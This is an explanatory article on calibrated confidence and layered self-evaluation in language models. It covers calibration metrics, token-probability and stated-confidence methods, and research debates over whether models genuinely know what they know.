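# Calibrated confidence and layered self-evaluation in language models

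## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to generate their answers this way. Right and wrong answers tend to be equally fluent, so a reader would like each answer to come with a confidence, which is a number, or a phrase standing for a number, that shows how much to believe the answer. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

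Forecasters have had ways of scoring confidence estimates since at least 1950. A language model can also rate its own answer, then rate that rating, and in principle continue indefinitely. Whether a model could use these layered ratings to tell reliably which of its claims deserve belief depends first on what the numbers are, and they come from several sources.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of human text, so its probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. In post-training, developers adjust the model using human ratings of its answers or rewards for correct ones, until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. Its probabilities then also reflect which answers earned reward.

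Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these "reasoning systems" with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. A confidence estimate made before the reasoning can only forecast whether the model will succeed, while one made afterwards can draw on the worked solution, so *CALIBER* (2026) keeps the two apart. Reasoning does not always improve calibration. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that prompting models to reason first raised their confidence, and raised it more when the answer was wrong, but *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.

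### Where a confidence comes from

The most direct source is the token probability. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so a researcher can read off the probability of each letter and rescale the four to sum to one. Suppose a model puts 0.42 on A, 0.14 on C and 0.07 each on B and D, with the rest scattered over tokens that are not options at all. Then A gets 0.42/0.70, a confidence of 60%. Free text is messier. The probability of a whole answer is a product,

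P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

which shrinks as the answer gets longer and splits between different wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" amount to the same answer, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out, yet the two compete for probability. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives a case where a model began a sentence with "At" at a probability of only 0.252, with "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) close behind. The low figure need not reflect any doubt about the answer.

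Most chatbot users have to ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is what the model writes in response, such as "73%" or "probably". It is easy to collect and works with any model, but the ratings tend to cluster on a few values. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Phrases are also harder to interpret because readers disagree about how much confidence they express. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to put a lower and an upper bound on the confidence that a hedged answer expressed. The English speakers' bounds were 23 points apart on average, and Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did.

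To measure P(True), researchers ask a model to judge an answer, as when they ask it to state its confidence, but they take the number from the token probabilities, so it need not be round. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model answer a question and then gave it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. For "Who was the first president of the United States?" and the proposed answer "George Washington", P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. This method also avoids the problem of competing wordings, because the verdict "True" can be worded only one way.

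Sampling agreement is measured by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often it gives the same answer. Terranova and colleagues drew ten answers per question and used the share of the most common one. With ten samples, that share can only move in steps of ten percentage points. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason to judge agreement by how well it ranks answers rather than by the percentage itself. A more serious weakness is that a model that has learned a common mistake can repeat it in every sample, which produces full agreement on a wrong answer.

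Finally, a model may decline to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts refusals and hedges among the behavioural signals that users read. A refusal shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, without showing what the threshold was. "I don't know" may therefore come from a model with very little information or from one with a strict standard for answering.

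These figures can disagree about the same answer. Terranova and colleagues compared token probability, sampling agreement, hedging phrases and stated percentages on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of the seven languages, using 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Token probability matched accuracy best, followed by sampling agreement, hedging phrases and stated percentages. Some verbal ratings gave the chosen option less than 25%, which cannot be right if the model chose the likeliest of the four options. This order did not always hold. When the researchers removed the answer options and tested a few mid-sized models, hedging phrases did slightly better than token probability, though both did badly. The comparison also left out the largest commercial systems, many of which do not reveal their token probabilities. A claim that a model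 "is well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence it refers to.

### One hundred answers

For example, a model might assign 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to another 50, of which 30 are right. Overall, 70 of the 100 answers are right, but the average confidence is 75%, so the model is overconfident by five percentage points.

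The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence for each bin of predictions. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve lies below it.

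The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. Suppose that 35 of the 60% answers had been right instead of 30. With two bins, the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin, it is zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 75% and the underconfidence in one group of answers cancels the overconfidence in the other. Research groups also bin differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each of ten bins, while Terranova and colleagues use bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between studies deserve little weight.

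The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer one takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages over all the answers. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. In the example,

Brier score = (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.205

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gave 50% every time would score 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. This has also made it attractive as a training reward.

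A user may care most about discrimination, which is how well high confidence picks out the right answers. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the probability of winning that bet, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. In 800 of them (40 × 20), the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 300 (30 × 10), the right answer has 60% and the wrong one 90%. The remaining 1,000 are ties, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

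A second model could give the same 100 answers with 70% confidence in each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use such a model to distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Confidence given | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 75% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% every time | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
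| First model, with each 90% changed to 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish any of its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score is slightly worse than the first model's. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions a decomposition of the Brier score into uncertainty, calibration and resolution that explains the difference. The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Miscalibration adds 0.005 to the first model's score, because its confidence is off by 0.1 on half of its answers and 0.1 squared is 0.01. Resolution subtracts 0.01, because the first model's confidence separates its answers into a group that is 80% right and a group that is 60% right. The first model therefore scores 0.205, while the second has no adjustment for calibration or resolution and stays at 0.21.

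The table's last row shows the first model after its 90s are corrected to match its track record. The correction removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling, a common fix that softens all of a model's probabilities together, works similarly. Anyone with a set of marked answers can easily fix this kind of miscalibration. The same approach can't fix the second model, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which leaves no way to rank them.

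A model can be calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are likely to be right. It can bring its ECE to zero by giving its average accuracy on a subject as its confidence in every answer. This matters when confidence is used to decide which questions the model should answer. If the first model declines whenever its confidence is below 75%, it answers 50 questions and gets 80% of them right. The second model has the same confidence in every answer, so it can only answer all the questions or none. Kadavath and colleagues report a single-question example from the researcher Owain Evans. A model asked to name a composite (non-prime) number from 1 to 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. A confidence of about 75% would be calibrated, but it would reflect how common composite numbers are.

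Discrimination also has defects as a measure. If every confidence the first model gives were halved, its AUROC would stay at 0.62, though the numbers would be useless as probabilities. AUROC also tends to depend on how good the model is at the task, so a stronger model can appear better at recognizing its errors when only its accuracy has improved. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find this problem in most measures of this kind. Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. In the models Terranova and colleagues studied, training to follow instructions generally improved the discrimination of token probability and sampling agreement but worsened their calibration.

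### Ratings of ratings

A language model that names Thomas Jefferson as the third president of the United States can also rate its confidence in that answer, for example at 90%. This rating is the first layer of self-assessment. A second layer rates the model's confidence in the 90% figure, perhaps at 70%, and a third would rate the 70%. Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition, and the preprint *Recursive Meta-Metacognition* proposes a hierarchy of this kind, in which each layer can be evaluated and refined.

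The first number, 90%, has a plain meaning. Jefferson was the third president, and over many questions one can count how often answers given 90% confidence are right. It is much harder to say what would make the 70% right, because a single answer cannot show that 90% was the proper confidence to have in it.

The 70% could be read as a 70% chance that answers of this kind are right nine times in ten, and a 30% chance that they are right, say, half the time. The model should then expect to be right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the time, and it should have given that single figure, which combines both layers, to begin with. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a principle of this form for people, on which confidence in a conclusion should equal one's expected reliability, an average over the reliabilities one thinks possible.

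A fair coin landing heads and a half-remembered date may both deserve 50% confidence, but a search would settle only the date. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard calibration measures treat these two kinds of uncertainty alike. A second layer of self-evaluation that distinguished them would be useful because it would show when looking something up is worthwhile.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes, then scores from 0 to 1 how well those confidences match its own sampling agreement. The researchers calculate the actual share of sentences where the two are close, and grade the model's score as 1 minus the squared difference. If six sentences in ten match and the model predicted 0.9, the grade is 1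 − 0.3², or 0.91. This second rating can therefore be checked, but against the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Liu and colleagues use "faithful calibration" for a match between stated confidence and intrinsic confidence, which they estimate by sampling agreement, and "factual calibration" for a match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that gives the same false answer every time with 100% confidence has perfect faithful calibration, even though the answer is wrong.

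A second rating may only repeat the first on a finer scale. Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, had 36 people judge which of two squares held more dots, rate their confidence as low or high, and then rate their certainty in that rating as low or high. Confidence tracked accuracy much better when people were certain of their confidence rating, so the second rating was informative. But the same people produced an equivalent pattern with a single four-point confidence scale when the researchers treated the two ends as "certain" and the two middle points as "uncertain". Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, asked 30 people which of two confidence ratings better matched their performance. The chosen ratings looked better on AUROC but not on a measure that allows for task accuracy, and the AUROC advantage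 faded when the two ratings were equal. The participants seem to have partly favoured extreme ratings instead of evaluating them.

Answering questions is a very different task for a language model than counting dots is for a person, but the same problem applies. If a model's second-layer confidence is higher for its confidence ratings of 95 than for its ratings of 60, the second number may only be repeating the first. Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models form a separate evaluation of their own judgements unless a prompt asks for one.

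### What an internal epistemology would require

A system's internal epistemology is its own working means of telling how much each of its claims deserves belief. This definition does not require a separate inner observer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also takes a functional view, counting an internal signal as self-monitoring if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Even so, the definition sets a demanding standard for a stack of ratings, which must track how much each claim deserves belief.

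The first layer of self-evaluation has to distinguish more reliable claims from less reliable ones, with probabilities close enough to the real frequencies to act on. Its confidence should also depend on what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model trained to predict its own success could be learning "how hard is this question in general?", which a well-informed bystander could estimate too. Each higher layer has to add information that the one below lacks, and the result has to affect the answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor settles on a diagnosis and then learns that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she becomes less confident and checks the case again. If a model's second layer registers doubt but the model still gives its answer with 90% confidence, the second layer has not changed the answer as it should.

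The hardest requirement to meet is that the evidence of reliability be independent of the confidence it is used to check. The same encyclopedia entry describes another doctor, who has reason to think himself unreliable but builds an excellent track record by marking his conclusions correct whenever he is confident of them. If the first model in the worked example graded its own 100 answers this way, counting as correct every answer to which it gave more than 50%, it would score 100 out of 100. It would then appear to have been underconfident, even though 30 of the answers were wrong. Adding another layer of self-evaluation would not obviously solve this, because no layer rates the top one.

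Researchers are divided among four views on how close language models come to meeting these demands. The first is that large models carry real information about their own correctness, which can be elicited with a suitable form of question. The second is that a written "90%" is more generated text, shaped by how people write about certainty, and may have little to do with whatever produced the answer. The third is that a model's ratings of its answers are prone to the same errors as the answers themselves, so only outside evidence, such as labelled answers, test results or searches, can correct them. The fourth is that how well models express doubt depends on whether their training rewarded expressing it well.

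## The view that models know what they know

The optimistic view is that the right question can bring out what a model knows about its own correctness. It goes back to experiments that Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted AI systems to be honest about their confidence, and reasoned that a system must first recognise what it does and does not know.

Their argument starts from multiple-choice tests. If a model gives calibrated probabilities when it picks among lettered options, it should also give calibrated probabilities that a proposed answer is true or false, because that question can be written with lettered options too. This should hold even when the proposed answer is the model's own. They argue that a model that also gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. Any of these steps could fail, so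 the researchers tested each one separately.

### Asking a model to mark its own answers

The experiments used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, almost always straight from pre-training, before any training on human feedback. On the multiple-choice questions in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, the biggest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, and including a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions they found hard, so good calibration did not depend on getting most answers right.

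Accuracy and calibration both dropped when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and the largest model avoided the new option even with solved examples in the prompt. A model can choose among concrete options just by comparing them, but with "none of the above" it has to judge each one separately, as it does in self-evaluation. Results were better with the true/false format, in which the model saw a question with either the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model's verdicts were well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%.

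The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, sums, story-completion passages, school maths problems and programming tasks. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was near 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This fits the optimistic reading that the model could already rank its answers to some extent and the examples taught it which probabilities to assign.

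Models have trouble spotting their own mistakes, since they produced them as plausible answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. As models grew, though, the gap widened between the accuracy of the answers they approved and their overall accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

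Self-evaluation also improved when the model saw several of its own attempts first. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", one prompt listed five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington) and then asked whether James Monroe was correct. The extra guesses helped considerably on all the short-answer tasks, and less on code and maths problems, where answers are long. They show the model the alternatives and how often each one comes up, though they add no facts from outside the model.

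P(True) is still a judgement about the world, because whether Monroe was the third president does not depend on the model. To get closer to self-knowledge, the researchers added a second measure, P(IK), for "I know", which predicts, before the model has proposed any answer, whether it will answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. The table gives the results for the largest model, first with training on trivia alone and then with training on every task listed except the school maths problems.

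| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The clearest example of transfer is in arithmetic, where a predictor trained only on trivia ranked sums very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its probabilities were inaccurate, so its Brier score was more than four times what it was after training on sums. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A user relying on these probabilities would have needed marked answers from the new task to correct them.

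P(IK) changed sensibly in response to material absent from its training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model put its chance of knowing the answer at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. On maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than incorrect hints, which still raised it somewhat.

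P(IK) might still only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. The model that answered correctly had the higher average in both sets, but only by five and seven points, even though it was right on every question and the other model was wrong on every question.

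In a second comparison, they trained models A and B to predict each other's successes. A predictor of A's successes worked equally well whether they built it from A or from B (AUROC 0.863 for both). A predictor of B's successes worked slightly better when they built it from B (0.872) than from A (0.846). These results show some self-knowledge, but it looks like a similar model could have supplied most of the estimate.

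### Putting the estimate into words

P(True) and P(IK) both require access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested whether a model could learn to state its confidence in writing. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, was bad at it in ways that people are not, so it could not just copy how confident people sound. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, such as additions and subtractions, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem.

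The next test used questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions, against 21% on the training problems, so it had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. Its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.22) than token probability (0.37) or a constant guess (0.34). On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant guess and worse than token probability, which scored 0.104.

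Lin and colleagues argue that the training mostly gave GPT-3 a way to express uncertainty it already had. With fifty examples in the prompt and no training, it was almost as well calibrated. When they replaced the confidence words "low" and "high" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", the results were very slightly better, so GPT-3 cannot have been relying on how people use the words. A simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both test sets, though its Brier score was only slightly worse on the questions with several answers.

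The weakness is in the training target, which was the same for every problem of a given type. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, "10 × 10 = 100" might get low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model trained this way learns how often it is right on each type of problem, which is information about itself, but it has no direct incentive to notice which particular answers are wrong.

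Training chatbots on human feedback distorts their token probabilities by shifting probability towards the answers that raters prefer. Kadavath and colleagues had found in a brief test that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this distortion. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 to state their confidence as a number. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question, which means the baseline measures agreement between samples. GPT-4's calibration errors were as follows.

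| Questions | ECE, ten samples | ECE, one guess with a stated probability | ECE, four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The last column comes from asking the model for four guesses, each with a probability, and taking the most likely one. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology, which has found that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives before committing to an answer. Asking for several guesses probably works for much the same reason as the list of brainstormed presidents.

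Stated confidence was not always better than confidence estimated from samples. Claude 1's stated confidence was slightly worse calibrated on two of the three question sets, and even GPT-4's lowest calibration error on common misconceptions was large, at 0.198. Stating confidence also mostly improved only calibration. On trivia, GPT-4's stated numbers were marginally worse than samples for identifying which answers to trust. For ChatGPT, P(True) estimated from samples had a higher calibration error than the ten-sample baseline on every question set.

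Developers have since replaced these models several times, commonly with ones trained to reason before they answer, and the evidence has become more mixed. In a 2025 review, Steyvers and Peters found some studies in which models could predict which problems they would solve, and others in which researchers concluded that models lack essential self-monitoring. They attribute part of the disagreement to method. Token probabilities tend to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so a researcher who uses them will reach a more favorable conclusion.

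Steyvers and Peters compare such measures to experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward when they have made a good decision. An observer infers the rats' confidence from how long they wait. They consider the real test for a language model to be whether it can report its own confidence. Training improves this ability. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to state its confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.83.

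But the same line of research also produced a result that counts against this view. Training a model to state its numerical confidence in a single answer did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. If the model has an underlying estimate of its own accuracy, both tasks should draw on it. A defender of the view could reply that training only improved how the model expresses that estimate in a particular format. Experiments on activations are better suited to settling whether this is true.

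### From one layer to many

The fullest proposal for stacking such ratings is Joshua D. Curry's preprint *Recursive Meta-Metacognition*, which is meant for people and AI systems alike. Above the levels that do the task, monitor the work and judge the monitoring, it adds one that examines the methods and biases behind those judgements. Each level adjusts the one below it by a weight w between 0 and 1:

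new state = (1 − w) × old state + w × correction

In the simplest case, the state is a single confidence. If the first layer assigns 90% to an answer, the second proposes 70%, and w is 0.5, the new confidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%. Applying the same correction again gives 75%, then 72.5%, and so on towards 70%. The confidence converges to 70% whether or not 70% was a better estimate than 90%, so convergence is not evidence of accuracy.

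The preprint predicts that a system of this kind would detect mistakes and improve how it detects them, and that it could refine the principles it uses to make ethical decisions. It supports these predictions with mathematical models and leaves empirical validation to future work.

Each level of the scheme needs information that the level below does not have. If the correction depends only on the first rating, every answer rated 90% gets the same new rating. This can repair calibration, as in the worked example of one hundred answers, but it cannot show which of the answers rated 90% are wrong.

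The preprint's states are richer than one number, which helps, but only up to a point. Each level's state is computed from the state directly beneath it. If I(correct; X) stands for how much a state X reveals about whether the answer is correct, and X₀, X₁ and X₂ are the states of successive levels, then a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(correct; X₂) ≤ I(correct; X₁) ≤ I(correct; X₀)

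Moving up the levels of self-evaluation can preserve or lose information about correctness, but cannot create it. A higher level may still make better use of the existing information, since a rating of 90% leaves out nearly everything that went into it. A higher level could also use new information. In the preprint, the third level's weight depends on a set of bias parameters, and estimating these from answers marked right or wrong would supply it, but the system would then no longer rely on self-evaluation alone.

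The list of brainstormed presidents is a modest example of a second evaluation that uses more information than the first. When the model judged the answer "James Monroe", it could also see four other attempts, which gave it evidence about its own uncertainty that the single answer had not.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, propose a single monitoring layer called the "Epistemic Control Loop". It would watch a model's internal activity for signs of instability, such as sampled answers that disagree or activations that drift. If it found any, it would slow the model down or trigger a check. It would also record the model's earlier firm conclusions to catch unjustified reversals.

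Rosenbacke and colleagues differ from the optimistic view in one respect: they think that current models have informative internal signals but no component that reads them. A layer that read these signals would have information that the written answer does not show, if the signals track errors. They present this as a hypothesis. They describe the loop as a conceptual synthesis, acknowledge that the link between instability and false statements may be weak or inconsistent, and leave the testing to later work.

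Studies of people give some support to the idea of stacked ratings. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgements about their own judgements remained informative up to the fourth order. In their own experiment, however, they found none of the extra noise that a separate system for the second rating should have added, so they conclude that one system probably produces both ratings from the same evidence.

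The closest thing to a test in language models comes from Liu and colleagues, whose model predicts how well its stated confidences match the agreement among its sampled answers. During training, the model writes several answers to a question, and the training reinforces those whose confidences match better than average. It then multiplies this reinforcement by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how accurate the prediction was, so an accuracy grade of 0.91 gives a factor of 1.91.

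They scored how well stated confidence matched sampling agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over ten sets of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.54 before this training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.83 when the second rating was included. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

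These are large gains in consistency, and the models also got better at the second rating itself as training went on. But Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score that compares sampling agreement with accuracy, and there the results were mixed. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the second rating improved the score for Qwen (from 0.26 to 0.19) and worsened it for Llama (from 0.20 to 0.26). The researchers used the second rating in training, where they could score it against a figure they had measured by sampling. The model did not use it to revise its confidence in an answer on the spot, as the recursive proposals envisage, and the researchers did not add a third layer.

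## The view that stated confidence is not self-knowledge

Sceptics accept most of the results in favour of self-knowledge but explain them differently. They argue that when a model writes "90%", it draws on how people talk about certainty and on which questions are hard in general. It could have learned both from its training text, and could then give sensible-looking ratings without knowing anything about itself. On how people talk about certainty, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

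Some models' ratings look more like a habit of phrasing than a judgement about each answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models judge an author's age. The models' average stated confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88 and varied little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated significantly higher confidence when they were wrong. Ratings were much better at predicting which model gave them than whether the answer was right.

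### Knowing which questions are hard

Suppose a forecaster knows only that contestants in history quizzes get 90% of famous dates right and 40% of obscure ones. For any typical contestant, the forecaster gives 90% confidence on a famous date and 40% on an obscure one. Over 1,000 questions, half of each kind, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. They also separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, which many language models would not easily reach. The forecaster does this without ever having met the contestant, so good calibration and good discrimination are not enough to show introspection.

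The difference is between two probabilities:

P(correct | question) and P(correct | question, this model's own state)

A model's stated confidence can reflect general knowledge of which questions are hard, rather than self-knowledge. A model has self-knowledge in the sense used here if its confidence helps predict its own success even after accounting for how hard the question is for comparable models. For example, a forecaster who knows only how hard obscure dates are in general might give a quiz contestant a 40% chance on every one, whereas a contestant with self-knowledge could pick out the ones he knows. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates a model's confidence from difficulty for a reference population in the same way, and points out that a model may be confident about a problem that most others find hard.

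Common measures of metacognition blur this distinction. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities and compared them with 36 people (high-school students, PhD students and engineers) on a smaller set of 153 questions. The best model slightly surpassed the human groups' averages overall, but most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. One metacognition score is 1 minus the ECE on very hard exam questions. A model can earn full marks on it with constant confidence, like the model that gave 70% every time. One self-awareness score is the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly and says it knows how to solve the problem, or answers wrongly and says it doesn't. A model that got only 5% of the questions right could score 95% on this by always saying it didn't know how to solve them. Such scores are useful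 for deciding how far to trust a model, but they can't show where its confidence comes from.

When researchers have tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, difficulty has usually accounted for most of the confidence. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for facts about famous entities and 3 for facts about obscure ones. Among the obscure items, confidence did not vary with the degree of fame. It did vary slightly with whether the model had known the specific fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance), so a sceptic has to allow for a trace of self-knowledge.

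In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions of its own success with another model's. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given only the question, Llama was right about its own success 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama's 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would score about as well. In a stronger result, two small models were given Llama 3.1 8B's answers and predicted which were correct. The one trained on the records of eight different models achieved an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the one trained on Llama 3.1 8B's record alone, so other models' mistakes evidently helped predict Llama's.

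### Twenty models and a shared scale

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) set out to measure the part of confidence that shared difficulty cannot explain. They define "individuated metacognition" as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities question by question, in a way specific to that model and without exercising those abilities. Solving the problem first and then reporting how it went therefore does not count.

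The researchers tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. These covered factual questions, university-level exam questions, contract clauses, competition maths, olympiad maths and scientific programming. For all but the contracts, they split each item into a bare question and helpful material, such as a Wikipedia passage, a list of answer options or a worked solution with the final answer blanked out. Before the attempt, they asked the model whether it thought it could answer correctly without the help. In a separate condition, they took only the questions the model had answered correctly with the help and asked whether it could have done so without it. Each time, the model wrote a brief explanation and then a yes or a no.

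Some models answer yes much more readily than others, which makes simple agreement between them misleading. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 30. The ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes as a hidden continuous rating that has passed the model's threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden ratings agree. The tetrachoric correlation for these two models would be 1.

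Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how many underlying scales account for the correlations among all 20 models. The largest factor explained about 55% of the variance on the factual questions and 48% on the exam questions, where the next largest explained 17%. They conclude that on such questions models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in the point on it where they stop saying yes. The contract questions fit this account less well, since the top two factors explained 36% and 31%. The researchers suspect that models which nearly always give the same answer make the later factors look larger than they are. The method's statistical assumptions failed for maths and programming, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

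A shared scale could still be accurate. To check, Moran and Whiting built a second scale from the models' right and wrong answers and compared the two. On factual questions the scales correlated at 0.59, but the correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models had the same result or gave the same verdict. The same exclusion lowered it from 0.43 to 0.08 on olympiad maths. Some of this drop is expected, because narrowing the range of difficulty weakens almost any correlation. When models judged competition maths problems after solving them with help, however, the correlation barely changed (0.36 to 0.34). In most conditions, the models' judgements agreed on which questions were hopeless or trivial but were a poor guide to the difficulty of the rest.

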